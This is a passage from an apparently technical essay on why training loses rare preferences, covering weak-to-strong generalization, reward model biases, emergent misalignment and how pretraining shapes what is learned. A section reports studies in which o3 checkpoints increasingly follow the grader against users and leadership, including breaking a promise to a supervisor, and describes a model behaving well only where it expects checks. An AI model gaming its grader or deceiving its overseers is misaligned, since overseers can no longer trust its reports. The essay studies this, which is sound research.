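Reinforcement learning gave the student more of these errors in every comparison. The best predictor was how much the student's confidence varied when the researchers repeated the supervisor's labelling. This variation had a rank correlation with the measure of 0.93 across the eight cases, and 0.89 without the most extreme one. Eight cases are very few, and Osooli and colleagues did not test whether reducing the variation would reduce the errors.

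A broader measure in the same paper also counts cases where the supervisor, like the student, was confidently wrong. Comparing the two measures shows whether errors arose where guidance was missing or where it was wrong. When both models had gone through reinforcement learning, 94% of the errors in the broader measure fell in the supervisor's blind spots on PKU-SafeRLHF, compared with 24% on HH-RLHF. Both measures miss most of the other possible losses of intent because they exclude the student's confident errors on pairs where the supervisor was confidently right. In those cases, the student loses an exception that its supervisor had taught correctly.

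I would not put much weight on the exact numbers. The students made between 2,339 and 2,802 errors on 5,000 test pairs, so they agreed with people only 44% to 53% of the time, which is close to guessing. For the most extreme pipeline, the number of confident errors also implies a much wider spread of confidence than the paper reports. The study's way of sorting errors is useful, but we can learn little from its results about a student that has learned most of what people wanted.

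*A Pilot Study of Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Safety, Toxicity, and Legal Reasoning* (Ye, Xiao and Hui, 2024) is an earlier study in which the students, though very small, did learn something. It used GPT-2 models of two sizes to recognise unsafe requests. The supervisor scored 0.725, the student 0.750 and the ceiling 0.863, for a PGR of 18%. In one example, the supervisor and the student both failed to refuse an unsafe request that the ceiling model refused. The student also did better than its supervisor at judging whether passages of a privacy policy were relevant to a question.

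On toxicity, the generated text scored an average of 0.259 for the supervisor, 0.222 for the student and 0.200 for the ceiling, where lower is better. The paper gives a PGR of 37%, but these averages imply 63%. The 37% is the share of the gap that remained. Average toxicity is a poor guide to safety, since a model could lower it by making mild replies milder without changing its rare, very toxic ones.

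### What an average can hide

The same problem affects PGR in general. Suppose 90% of test conversations call only for the broad rule, 9% for the adjustment and 1% for exceptions like Ana's, and that the three models have these accuracies:

| Type of conversation | Supervisor | Student | Ceiling | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule (90%) | 75% | 95% | 97% | 91% |
| Adjustment (9%) | 60% | 80% | 90% | 67% |
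| Exception (1%) | 70% | 10% | 90% | −300% |
| All | 73.6% | 92.8% | 96.3% | 85% |

The student gets nearly all the exceptions wrong, including most of those its supervisor got right, and still has a PGR of 85%. If it had matched the ceiling on exceptions, its PGR would have been 88%.

A three-point difference in PGR is easy to miss when the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling model is narrow. *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025) reports a test of 500 mathematics problems in which the supervisor solved 11.4% and the ceiling model 19.6%, so a single problem changes PGR by 2.4 points. PGR can also fall when the student improves. When Ye and colleagues combined the votes of several supervisors, the student's safety score rose from 0.750 to 0.754, but PGR fell slightly because the supervisors had improved more.

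A PGR of 100% would not show that the student learned Ana's exception either, because it means only that the student matches the ceiling model on average. If the ceiling model also misses the exception, the student's failure doesn't lower its PGR. In the preference experiments, the "true" labels are human choices, which are themselves feedback. If the raters judged Ana's conversations by the general rule, a student that respected her wishes would have a lower PGR.

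None of these experiments reports recovery separately for common rules, exceptions and personal values. The nearest result comes from a chess experiment in which Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to easy puzzles only, then tested them on puzzles of all difficulties. This raised the models' average accuracy, and the gains often extended to puzzles well above the training range, but on the hardest puzzles the models did no better than before, or slightly worse. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) found that training newer language models helps less as training and test questions differ more in difficulty. Training on hard questions often failed to help with easy ones and sometimes made performance on them worse. Both results concern difficulty, but an exception need not be difficult. Ana's wish, for example, is easy to follow once the model knows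 about it.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) comes closer to the question of rare cases. It studies data in which a misleading feature matches the right answer in all but a minority of examples. The student's gain depends on how common that minority is in each model's data. Retraining the student with a method based on its confidence improved the gain substantially when the groups were very unequal. However, these minorities are defined by a misleading feature rather than by different human preferences.

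A more informative experiment would plant known exceptions in the data and sort the test cases by whether the supervisor had labelled them correctly. If the student mostly lost exceptions that the supervisor had labelled correctly, the likely causes would be early stopping, the confidence loss or the filtering of odd labels, all of which a developer could change. If it mostly lost exceptions that the supervisor had mislabelled, the developer would need better feedback or a student that had already learned them. The test set would need a much higher share of exceptions than ordinary traffic, because 5,000 random conversations would include only about 50 like Ana's.

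## Supervisor errors that are easier to learn than the intent

A student can outperform its supervisor by stopping training early only if it learns the supervisor's errors more slowly than the intent. Burns and colleagues found that a student quickly learns the errors its supervisor makes on the longest prompts. Human raters also make errors that follow simple patterns, such as favouring long or neatly formatted answers. Nearly every answer has a length and a format, so a model has many chances to learn these preferences.

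### An error in the broad rule

Suppose raters overstate the broad rule in the running example. A reply that recommends professional help looks responsible, so they reward it a little too much, and the feedback contains 1.2 of the rule where the intent contains 1.0. This systematic error of 0.2 is twice the size of Ana's exception. It has the same eigenvalue as the rule, so the model copies it at the same speed:

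| Training time t | Rule (intent: 1.0) | Adjustment (intent: 0.3) | Ana's exception (intent: 0.1) | Error against the feedback | Error against the intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.002 | 0.112 | 0.072 |
| 5 | 1.19 | 0.12 | 0.005 | 0.042 | 0.079 |
| 20 | 1.20 | 0.26 | 0.018 | 0.008 | 0.048 |
| 100 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0.041 |
| 500 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.099 | below 0.000001 | 0.040 |

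At t = 20 the model has learned almost all of the raters' error, but 82% of Ana's exception is still missing. A developer who compares the model with the feedback measures an error of only 0.008, the same as when the labels were accurate. The true error is 0.048, and the raters' mistake accounts for 0.04 of it.

Early stopping doesn't help here. At t = 1.8 the model has learned the right amount of the rule but has barely started to learn the adjustment, so its total error is higher than at t = 20. No stopping time brings the error below 0.04. If the same mistake lay in a separate pattern with an eigenvalue of 0.01, the model would have learned only 18% of it by t = 20, and the mistake would add about 0.001 to the error.

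In Ana's own conversations, where the right output is about 0, the model's output at t = 20 rises from 0.82 to 1.02. If training ran to the end, the output would be 0.2, because the model would learn her exception fully but also keep the raters' exaggeration.

If an error has a larger eigenvalue than some component of the intent, the model copies a larger fraction of the error than of that component at every point in training. The same holds when data are limited.

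A model can also depend on an easy error more heavily than the raters did. Suppose length contributes 0.3 to raters' scores and has an eigenvalue of 1, while quality contributes 1.0 and has an eigenvalue of 0.01. The raters' scores then have a correlation of 0.29 with length. By t = 20 the model has learned all of the length component but only 18% of the quality component, so its scores have a correlation of 0.86 with length, even though it gives length no more weight than the raters did.

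This may partly explain a pattern that *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites from earlier work. In open human preference datasets, people chose the longer answer 56% to 63% of the time, but the scores of reward models trained on those choices depended strongly on length.

### Length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*SEAL* (2024), an early attempt to measure such errors, looked at examples where language-model labellers disagreed with human preferences. The reward model failed to match the human preference in 26% of them. This single rate doesn't separate inconsistent choices, which no model could predict, from features that the reward model systematically overrates.

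*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) isolated five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery (agreeing too much with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took 100 questions and had a language model rewrite an answer to contain more of it. The model then rewrote the result to reverse the change, so that both answers in a pair had been rewritten and differed mainly in that feature. Three people judged each pair, and the researchers compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models.

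The reward models disagreed with the majority on 39.4% of pairs on average, and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. They strongly favored lists, but this was mostly not an error, since people favored lists about as much. They also chose flattering answers about as often as people did. But general-purpose language models, which developers often use instead of human raters to pick the better answer, chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

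To look for the source of the biases, the researchers examined 2,500 examples from the reward models' training data. When only one of two answers used a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% for jargon. Across the five features, the average correlation with people's choices on the rewritten pairs was −0.12, while the correlation with a reward model's choices was +0.36.

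These figures probably overstate how much the models exaggerate, because they show only which answer scores higher, not by how much. A reward model that reproduced the 54.4% exactly would give jargon a bonus of only 0.18 points, but if two answers differed only in jargon, the one with more jargon would always score higher. Even a small bonus can do a lot of harm later, since reinforcement learning pushes a model towards whatever scores higher, and adding jargon is easier than improving an answer.

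Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to correct the biases with new training pairs. They took existing pairs in which neither answer had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the answer people had rejected, and kept the other as preferred. Training on these pairs reduced the average disagreement with people from 39.4% to 32.5%, without lowering the models' scores on a general benchmark. Disagreement fell by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length.

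Disagreement rose by about 4 or 5 points on lists and flattery. The reward models had already chosen flattering answers less often than people did, and the new pairs widened that gap. The method penalizes a feature wherever it appears, so it can create a new systematic error when people really do prefer that feature. With 100 pairs per feature and three judges per pair, the smaller changes are uncertain.

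### Training on tied pairs

A gentler remedy is to show the model pairs of equally good answers that differ only in an irrelevant feature, labeled as ties. Wang and colleagues describe a proof by Moya and colleagues that, in a simplified model of preference learning, this reduces reliance on irrelevant features without harming learning of the relevant ones.

The usual formula for reward models counts a tie as half a win for each answer. The loss on a tied pair is smallest when the two scores are equal, and it rises by about z²/8 when they differ by a small amount z. If the answers differ only in length, this works like a ridge penalty that applies only to length.

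Suppose people choose the longer answer 60% of the time and length is the only feature the model can use. The model fits these choices by scoring the longer answer 0.41 points higher. If we add one tie for every rated pair and count each tie as half a win, the longer answer wins 55% of the time and its advantage falls to 0.20 points. With nine ties for every rated pair, it falls to 0.04. Ties can shrink a preference to almost nothing but can't reverse it, so they avoid the overcorrection that Bharadwaj and colleagues found.

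Someone still has to decide which differences are irrelevant. If a developer made tied pairs from replies with and without a recommendation to see a therapist, the model would learn that the recommendation doesn't matter, which is wrong both for Ana and for someone in serious distress. Wang and colleagues note two open problems: how to construct ties automatically and how to choose which features to use them on.

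### Changing the weight of each rating

Wang and colleagues changed how much each preference pair counted but left the pairs themselves unchanged. They tested their reward model, a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, on RM-Bench, which has a correct and an incorrect answer to each question, each written in several styles from short and plain to long and formatted. The correct answer has the richer style on Easy items, the styles match on Normal items, and the incorrect answer has the richer style on Hard items. The model scored 87.6% on Easy items, 70.6% on Normal and a worse-than-chance 42.4% on Hard.

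To find better weights for the training pairs, the researchers sampled many slightly altered versions of the trained model that still fitted the training data well. If the versions that fitted a pair better also tended to do better on Hard items, giving that pair more weight should improve performance on Hard items. The researchers estimated this influence for each of 74,508 pairs, calculated the smallest change in the pair weights that should make the model worse on Easy items and better on Hard ones, and retrained the model with the new weights. About 5% of the pairs received a negative weight. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs, in effect reversing roughly 3,900 human judgements.

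The first version set targets for the three levels of difficulty only. A later version set separate targets for each subject area:

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | Easy items where the model should answer a harmless request | Separate benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 96.3% | 77.4% |
| Reweighted by difficulty | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% | 76.0% |
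| Reweighted by difficulty and subject | 82.0% | 71.2% | 52.6% | 94.6% | 73.1% |

Reweighting by difficulty raised accuracy on Hard items by 14.2 points and lowered it on Easy items by 14.0. Accuracy on Normal items, where style gives no help, barely changed. The method therefore removed much of the systematic error but did not teach the model more about which answers are correct. On chat questions, it brought accuracy on both Easy and Hard items to about 66%. On programming questions, it had almost no effect, and accuracy on Hard items stayed near 29%.

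The side effect on harmless requests is close to a loss of a small component of intent. These items test whether a reward model prefers a helpful answer to an unnecessary refusal. Refusals are usually short, so a correction against length also favours them. The researchers traced much of the damage to 2,112 training pairs, under 3% of the data, in which people had chosen an answer at least twice as long as the short refusal they rejected. The method had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the human choice in more than a quarter of them. When the researchers reset the weights to 1 and retrained, the fall on the harmless-request items shrank from 44.1 to 13.3 points, and the gain on Hard items remained.

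This side effect was easy to find because RM-Bench has a category for it, even though overall accuracy on the benchmark had changed by only 0.4 points. If the same correction had damaged a preference as rare as Ana's, no score would have shown it. The version with separate targets for each subject protected the answers to harmless requests but lowered the score on the separate benchmark by 4.3 points, perhaps because it damaged something that none of its fifteen targets covered.

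The gains are somewhat uncertain because RM-Bench defined the targets and measured the result, and the researchers consulted the separate benchmark when choosing their settings. Estimating the influence of the pairs also took about 2,000 hours on a recent graphics processor. However, the weights calculated for this model can be reused for others. They raised accuracy on Hard items by 16.0 points in a smaller Gemma model and 13.6 points in a larger one, but by only 2.8 points in a Llama model.

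### When every task has a grader

In reinforcement learning, a model trains on many different tasks, and a grader, such as a reward model or a program that runs tests, scores its attempts. The tasks may have little in common apart from being graded, so working out what the grader rewards is a strategy that helps on all of them.

The arithmetic of the grief and break-up messages suggests how strong this effect could be. Suppose that, among 100 equally common tasks, practice at a specialised skill improves only one, while practice at a shared strategy improves all 100 by the same amount. The shared strategy then has an eigenvalue about 100 times as large. This is only an analogy, because reinforcement learning doesn't follow the fixed-kernel formula exactly.

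Doing what the developers want also works across tasks. It leads to different behaviour from tracking the grader only where the grader's rewards don't match what the developers intended, and there tracking the grader scores higher. A few flawed graders among many good ones could be enough for training to favour tracking the grader.

*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows how training can spread a trait that isn't directly rewarded. It uses the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which relates the change in a trait's frequency to the covariance between the trait and success, in this case reward. In a small simulation, the reward depended only on the hidden quality of each action. A trait that didn't affect the reward became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when it was negatively correlated. It couldn't spread if none of the available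 actions had it. Similarly, if an assistant never leaves out the therapy advice during training, no reward can reinforce leaving it out for Ana.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring the training pressures that make traits more common. Such measurements could test claims about how traits spread, which have so far rested mostly on qualitative arguments. One claim is that more varied training makes a model more likely to seek reward. *Physics of RL* supports this with a toy model in which enough variety in the training tasks can make reasoning about reward dominant by the end of training, even if it is very unlikely at first.

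### Testing whether a model follows its grader

This is hard to check by watching a model, because models that follow the grader and models that follow the developers usually behave alike. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) told the two apart by changing what a model believed. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents, such as articles and memos, in which the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer the opposite. They fine-tuned a second copy on documents with the two preferences swapped. If each copy writes code in the style it believes the grader rewards, the model is following the grader.

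The comparison requires documents that describe both the grader's preference and the users'. When documents described only the grader's preference, a model might reasonably infer that users wanted the same thing and adopt the style to please them.

The researchers applied the test to four versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law. Results changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, so it's unlikely that the later versions were simply better at absorbing the documents. The trend was clear on some evaluations and weak or mixed on others.

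Their full paper, *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could then finish its task only by using it. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing the task | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
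|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke its promise about as often before reading any of the documents as it did after reading ones that favoured finishing the task. Most of the difference therefore came from the copy that believed the grader rewards honesty. A developer who saw only that copy would conclude that the model had learned to keep its promises.

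In tests on models trained to please a particular party, the method usually identified that party. The exception was a model trained to please users, which appeared to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four evaluations. The method may therefore overstate how much a model follows its grader, but such a bias wouldn't easily explain why the effect grew during training.

The result may not hold for other models. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) repeated the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and its training differ in many ways from the model in the original test, so it isn't clear which difference explains the different results.

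If models learn to follow the grader, the remedies for length bias may not carry over. Those remedies add or emphasise examples in which the longer answer is not the better one, so that a model relying on length does badly. As Højmark and colleagues point out, a model that correctly predicts its grader will also do well on any new example, because the same grader scores it. If a developer adds conversations like Ana's and rewards the assistant for respecting her wish, a model that follows the grader will respect it there but may still ignore it in conversations that it predicts will not be checked.

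## How pretraining changes which components come first

Researchers have mostly measured learning order in networks that started from random weights. Fine-tuning starts from a model already trained on a vast amount of human writing, so a pattern that would take a randomly initialized network thousands of steps to learn may need only a small adjustment. The patterns that pretraining makes easy to learn are also not necessarily smooth or simple.

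### A pretrained model's own kernel

A network's kernel depends on its weights, so pretraining changes the kernel's eigenfunctions and the order in which the model learns them.

Honesty, for example, is hard to define by wording alone, since a false excuse, an invented citation and an inflated sales figure look nothing alike. If pretraining has produced an internal feature that is active in all three cases, correcting the model on one also changes its answers on the others. "Be honest" is then close to a single eigenfunction with a large eigenvalue. A randomly initialized network has no such feature and would have to learn the cases more or less separately.

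The model can learn Ana's exception much faster if a feature marks all her conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations are hers, and a correction on one of her messages moves the reply to it by 1. With the feature, the correction also moves the replies to her other messages by 1, and her exception has an eigenvalue of 0.01, as in the running example. If her messages instead fall into 50 equally common kinds, and a correction on one kind doesn't affect the rest, the eigenvalue is 0.0002. With a fixed kernel, the model learns half of the exception by about t = 69 in the first case and t = 3,470 in the second.

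This reasoning requires fine-tuning to follow the pretrained kernel at least roughly. Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tested this on 14 language tasks and found that fine-tuning often does so when the task is posed as filling in a missing word. Rahimi Afzal and colleagues show why penalizing movement away from the pretrained weights helps. With the penalty, their limit on how far the weights can move levels off instead of growing with training time, but too strong a penalty stops the model from learning the task. Sun and Raskutti (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for LLM Fine-tuning Using Early Stopping for Non-random Initialization*, extend the theory of early stopping to pretrained models and link the benefit of more examples to how quickly the kernel's eigenvalues shrink.

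Some direct evidence suggests that the leading eigenfunctions of trained networks are meaningful. In *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK*, Lin (2025) trained a small network to add two numbers modulo 29. Such a network is known to solve this task by computing waves in each number, then combining them into waves in the sum. After training, the 56 leading eigenfunctions matched the waves in the separate numbers, and the next 56 matched the waves in the sum and the difference. The match with the sum was weak at first and rose as the network learned to add pairs of numbers it had not seen in training. In Gemma-3-270M, a small pretrained language model, the leading eigenfunctions matched grammatical features such as parts of speech better than a standard analysis of the model's activations did. However, grammatical features are very different from moral concepts such as honesty, and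 I know of no similar measurement for a moral concept.

### Kernels that change during training

Kernels also change during training, usually in favour of the target, as more of it comes to lie in patterns with large eigenvalues. Researchers call this change alignment.

In *What can linearized neural networks actually say about generalization?*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2021) trained networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, using the eigenfunctions of a network's initial kernel as targets. Networks took longer to fit eigenfunctions with smaller eigenvalues and predicted them less accurately on new images, so the initial kernel gave the right order of difficulty even though it changed during training. When they trained a network on the 500th eigenfunction, the kernel's alignment with that eigenfunction rose far more than its alignment with any other of the first 1,000.

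Atanasov, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2021), in *Neural Networks as Kernel Learners*, found that in networks with small initial weights, the kernel can take on the target's structure before the loss falls appreciably. After that, the kernel only grows in scale, and the trained network matches kernel regression with the final kernel. The effect was weaker when the inputs varied more in some directions than in others, as real data do. *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also reports that alignment rose in BERT-small, a pretrained language model, during fine-tuning on 1,024 film reviews.

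The order of learning depends on how the kernel changes. Suppose it gains one new direction that matches the labels as a whole. In the running example, that direction contains the rule, the adjustment and Ana's exception in the proportions 1.0 to 0.3 to 0.1. If it comes to dominate the kernel, the model learns the same fraction of each at any given time, so the exception no longer lags behind. But the direction also includes the raters' systematic errors, because it matches their feedback. If the network instead develops separate directions for separate patterns, as in the theory of Saxe and colleagues, it still learns the strongest patterns first.

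A kernel can also align with the training labels without capturing the pattern behind them. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues trained three models on the 400th eigenfunction. On new images, regression with the initial kernel reached 92.8% accuracy, the ordinary network reached 64.7%, and regression with the trained network's kernel reached 57.8%. Yet the last model fitted its training labels much faster than the first. Canatar and Pehlevan (2022), in *A Kernel Analysis of Feature Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, found a similar gap among 36 image classifiers. The last two layers of one classifier were almost perfectly aligned with the training labels, but it reached only 75.2% accuracy on new images, while the best classifier reached 94.7%. A model that quickly fits Ana's rated conversations may still get her next one wrong.

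### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning a chat model on harmful answers in one narrow area can make it give harmful answers in many others. Betley and colleagues discovered this effect, called emergent misalignment, by training a model to write insecure code. Experts in a pre-registered survey failed to predict it. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, asked why a model trained only on bad medical advice also learns to give harmful answers on other topics.

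In an early version of the experiments, a model fine-tuned on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions. It also gave misaligned answers to about 40% of general questions, which were unlike the training data. The researchers had wanted the model to learn a narrow exception, giving bad advice on medicine but otherwise behaving as before.

The researchers first tried to teach the model to give bad advice only about medicine by mixing in good advice on other subjects. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The broad misalignment went away only when they diluted the bad advice to 1:12, and the model then gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. So the mixtures either taught the model both behaviours or taught it very little of either.

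Penalising changes to the model's other answers worked better. While training the model on bad medical advice, the researchers also showed it good and bad advice on other subjects and penalised any change in the probabilities it gave to those answers, measured by Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the original chat model. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. With a weaker penalty, some models looked equally narrow but became broadly misaligned when the researchers scaled up the learned change in the weights, so they had learned the broad behaviour too weakly for it to be noticed before.

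Soligo and colleagues then compared the broad and narrow solutions in three ways. They made each comparison for a single vector added to the model's activations and for two sizes of LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to the model's fixed weights.

| Test | What they did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | Scaled each learned change up and down and measured the loss on the medical data | The broad solution reached a lower loss, typically with a smaller change |
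| Stability | Mixed random noise into each learned change | The loss of the narrow solution rose faster |
| Persistence | Removed the penalty from the narrow solution and kept training | The model became broadly misaligned again |

A kernel with a lot of spillover would give the efficiency result. Suppose one unit of correction on medical questions moves the medical answers by 1 and the answers to other questions by 0.9. Moving only the medical answers by 1 then takes 5.3 units of correction on medicine and 4.7 units in the opposite direction on other questions, and the weights end up 2.3 times as far from where they started as they would after training on medicine alone. The penalty supplies the opposing corrections, which the medical data don't contain.

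With squared loss and an exact fit to the data, a model that had reached the narrow solution would stay there after the penalty was removed. The real model didn't, probably because its loss on the medical data could still fall and each further training step also changed its behavior on other subjects.

The broad solution fits the medical data better, which is odd because both were free to give bad medical advice. The narrow model may do worse because it has to decide whether a question is medical and sometimes gets it wrong. The usual loss for language models, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the training answer, penalises rare, large mistakes heavily. Suppose the narrow model gives the bad answer a probability of 0.95 on 95% of questions and 0.001 on the rest, while the broad model gives it 0.75 every time. The narrow model's average probability is higher (0.90), but so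 is its average loss, at 0.39 compared with 0.29. I find this explanation only partly convincing, because chat models recognise medical questions easily and could treat doubtful cases as medical.

For Ana, the danger is the opposite of the one in earlier sections. If developers fine-tune the assistant only on her conversations, it may quickly learn her exception but not its limits, and also stop recommending help to strangers in distress. The experiments also show that a model can learn such limits, since training with the penalty finds a narrow solution.

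These results don't show that exceptions in general are hard to learn. Harmfulness is an unusually prominent concept in a chat model, partly because developers train such models to avoid it. Soligo and colleagues also report that the broad solution is "more influential in the pre-training distribution" than the narrow one. An exception unlike any prominent broad concept may spread much less. Ordinary feedback also contains many examples of the general rule, which counteract the spread, although the mixing experiments suggest that such examples can suppress the exception too.

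### How far a correction spreads

If spillover causes the broad misalignment, the misalignment should be strongest on questions that the original model represents similarly to the training data. Li, Dai and colleagues tested this in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) with six models and four harmful datasets. Before fine-tuning, they measured how far the model's activations on each of 822 questions were from its average activations on the training prompts. After fine-tuning, questions closer to the training data drew more harmful answers. The average rank correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset, compared with −0.07 for the models before fine-tuning.

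The correlation probably overstates how well distance predicts the answer to a single question, because the researchers averaged questions in groups of up to 20 and chose the model layer that gave the best result. Distance also failed to predict the effect of adding a random word fragment to a question, which sometimes changed the answers a lot. The general pattern still matches the kernel account's prediction.

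Li, Dai and colleagues dispute Soligo and colleagues' claim that models trained on different harmful data end up with the same internal direction for misalignment. The directions from medical and financial advice were similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means identical and 0 unrelated), but the similarity between those from medical advice and insecure code was −0.04. Removing the insecure-code direction from a model trained on medical advice raised its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing its own direction lowered the rate to 1.3%. Rewriting the same content in another format, such as turning advice into code, cut the rate of misalignment by 52.5% on average. Models may therefore have a single, easily learned direction for "be harmful" across conversations that ask for advice, but not across everything they do, and the same could be true of "be honest".

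Other results also suggest that the effect may not be a fixed property of a model. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to undo the misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely due to a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the model could again go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment. Changing the learning rate doesn't seem to be an easy solution, however. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* reports that none of 29 learning schedules, tested on one model and one kind of data, improved broad alignment without raising the training loss.

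### Values that come from pretraining

Where feedback provides little information, a model keeps much of what it had before. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, found a clear example in reward models, which usually start out as language models. They had ten leading reward models score every possible one-token answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Reward models built on Meta's Llama ranked words about agency, such as "freedom" and "success", higher than those built on Google's Gemma, while the Gemma models ranked words about communion, such as "love" and "friends", higher. The language models they were built on already showed the same difference.

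To rule out differences in the feedback, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma on identical data with identical settings. The gap between the two narrowed early, then stopped closing about a third of the way through training. More data reduced the gap, but it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs or more to mitigate it. Models built on a third family, Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. A gap also remained in other developers' Llama and Gemma reward models after more than 630,000 pairs, though the training of those models included a term that preserves the original model's ability to generate text.

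Limited data might explain why the gap stopped closing. With limited data, as with early stopping, a model moves only part of the way from its pretrained value towards the value in the feedback. Suppose the feedback has a value of 0, favouring neither freedom nor love. If one model starts at +0.5, the other starts at −0.5, and both move 67% of the way, they end at +0.17 and −0.17. More examples would bring them closer together. This example is simplified, since Llama and Gemma have different kernels and would move by different fractions.

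One-word answers are a narrow test, and neither love nor freedom is a wrong answer. But the result changes what it means for a small component to survive, because a trained model can hold a value its raters never expressed, and two models that learn from the same raters can still differ in their values.

### Large and small directions in the weights

One could look for the broad rule and the exceptions directly in the weights. In *Preference Tuning as Spectral Update Reorganization*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a singular value decomposition to write the change that preference training makes to each weight matrix as a sum of independent directions, ordered by size. They called the 16 largest directions the head and the remaining 48 or so the tail. In 12 combinations of model, training method and data, a few directions grew much larger than the rest during training, but the tail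 never disappeared.

They then trained two adapters on synthetic tasks with checkable answers. One run favoured tasks with short, direct solutions, and the other favoured tasks that need several steps. They loaded the full change, the head or the tail into the original model and measured accuracy:

| Part loaded | Direct run, familiar tasks | Direct run, unfamiliar tasks | Multi-step run, familiar tasks | Multi-step run, unfamiliar tasks |
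|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 8.6% | 16.1% | 8.6% |
| Full change | 22.6% | 6.3% | 21.0% | 1.3% |
| Head only | 0.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% | 17.5% |
| Tail only | 15.7% | 8.9% | 15.9% | 8.3% |

The tail alone barely changed the model's behaviour. The head alone changed it a great deal, often for the worse, so the head accounts for most of the change but not the improvement. When the researchers combined the head from one run with the tail from the other, the model behaved most like the run the head came from.

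A further experiment kept only the head (the 16 largest directions) or only the tail (the rest) after every training step. In the multi-step run, ordinary training raised average accuracy on familiar tasks from 13.9% to 32.5%, while head-only training raised it to 19.8%. On unfamiliar tasks, head-only training lowered average accuracy from 6.8% to 2.3%. The large directions are therefore not enough to learn the full solution. Tail-only training left every average score unchanged. This may be weak evidence about what the tail can learn, since deleting the head after each step could remove nearly all of that step's progress.

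Zhang and colleagues suggest, but don't claim to have established, that behaviour shared by many examples collects in the head, while conditional or rarely reinforced behaviour stays in the tail. This doesn't follow from kernel theory, because an eigenfunction is a pattern over inputs, such as "recommend help to everyone except Ana", while a singular direction is a pattern in one weight matrix. The size of a singular direction measures how much the weights changed, which can differ from how much the outputs changed. A weight change of size 0.1 acting on activations of size 100 changes the layer's output by 10, whereas one of size 1 acting on activations of size 1 changes it by 1. Ana's exception could lie in the head, the tail or both. To find out, researchers would have to remove each part and test the model on known exceptions, which Zhang and colleagues didn't do.

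### Bringing out a feature the model nearly has

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, give a theory of how pretraining can make a fine component easy to learn. They model intent as a sum of separate tasks, each of which depends on a single direction in input space. Pretraining has narrowed the student's search for each direction to a small subspace. The supervisor is a small network that has learned one task well, and the student trains on the supervisor's scores for inputs drawn mostly from that task's subspace.

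If the subspace has s dimensions, the student finds the right direction after about s^(3/2) examples, up to logarithmic factors. The number of dimensions in the full input space has little effect on how many examples it needs. In the paper's simulation, the full space had 1,024 dimensions and the subspace had 128. Among the student's units for the target task, those that started close enough to the right direction and had suitable signs reached an alignment of about 0.95 with it within 10,000 steps.

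The student also kept what it knew about a second, related task. But when the researchers trained the same student on correct labels for inputs from the whole space, training on the target task overwrote the second one. After 20 million steps, the units for the second task had drifted to an alignment of about 0.8 with the target, and the units for the target task had still not converged. The assistant could lose Ana's exception in the same way if developers train it on a related rule using conversations of every kind.

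This doesn't mean that weak supervision is better than correct labels. The two students trained on different inputs, and the first also applied a special transformation to the supervisor's scores, so much of its advantage comes from asking about the right inputs. In the theorem, the supervisor's errors limit the student's accuracy on the target task. The student surpasses the supervisor by keeping its other abilities rather than by correcting the supervisor's mistakes. The theory also covers only the first layer of the network. Awano and Suzuki note that ordinary training of the second layer would push the weights of the other tasks towards zero, because the supervisor's scores contain no information about those tasks.

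### When a fine correction survives

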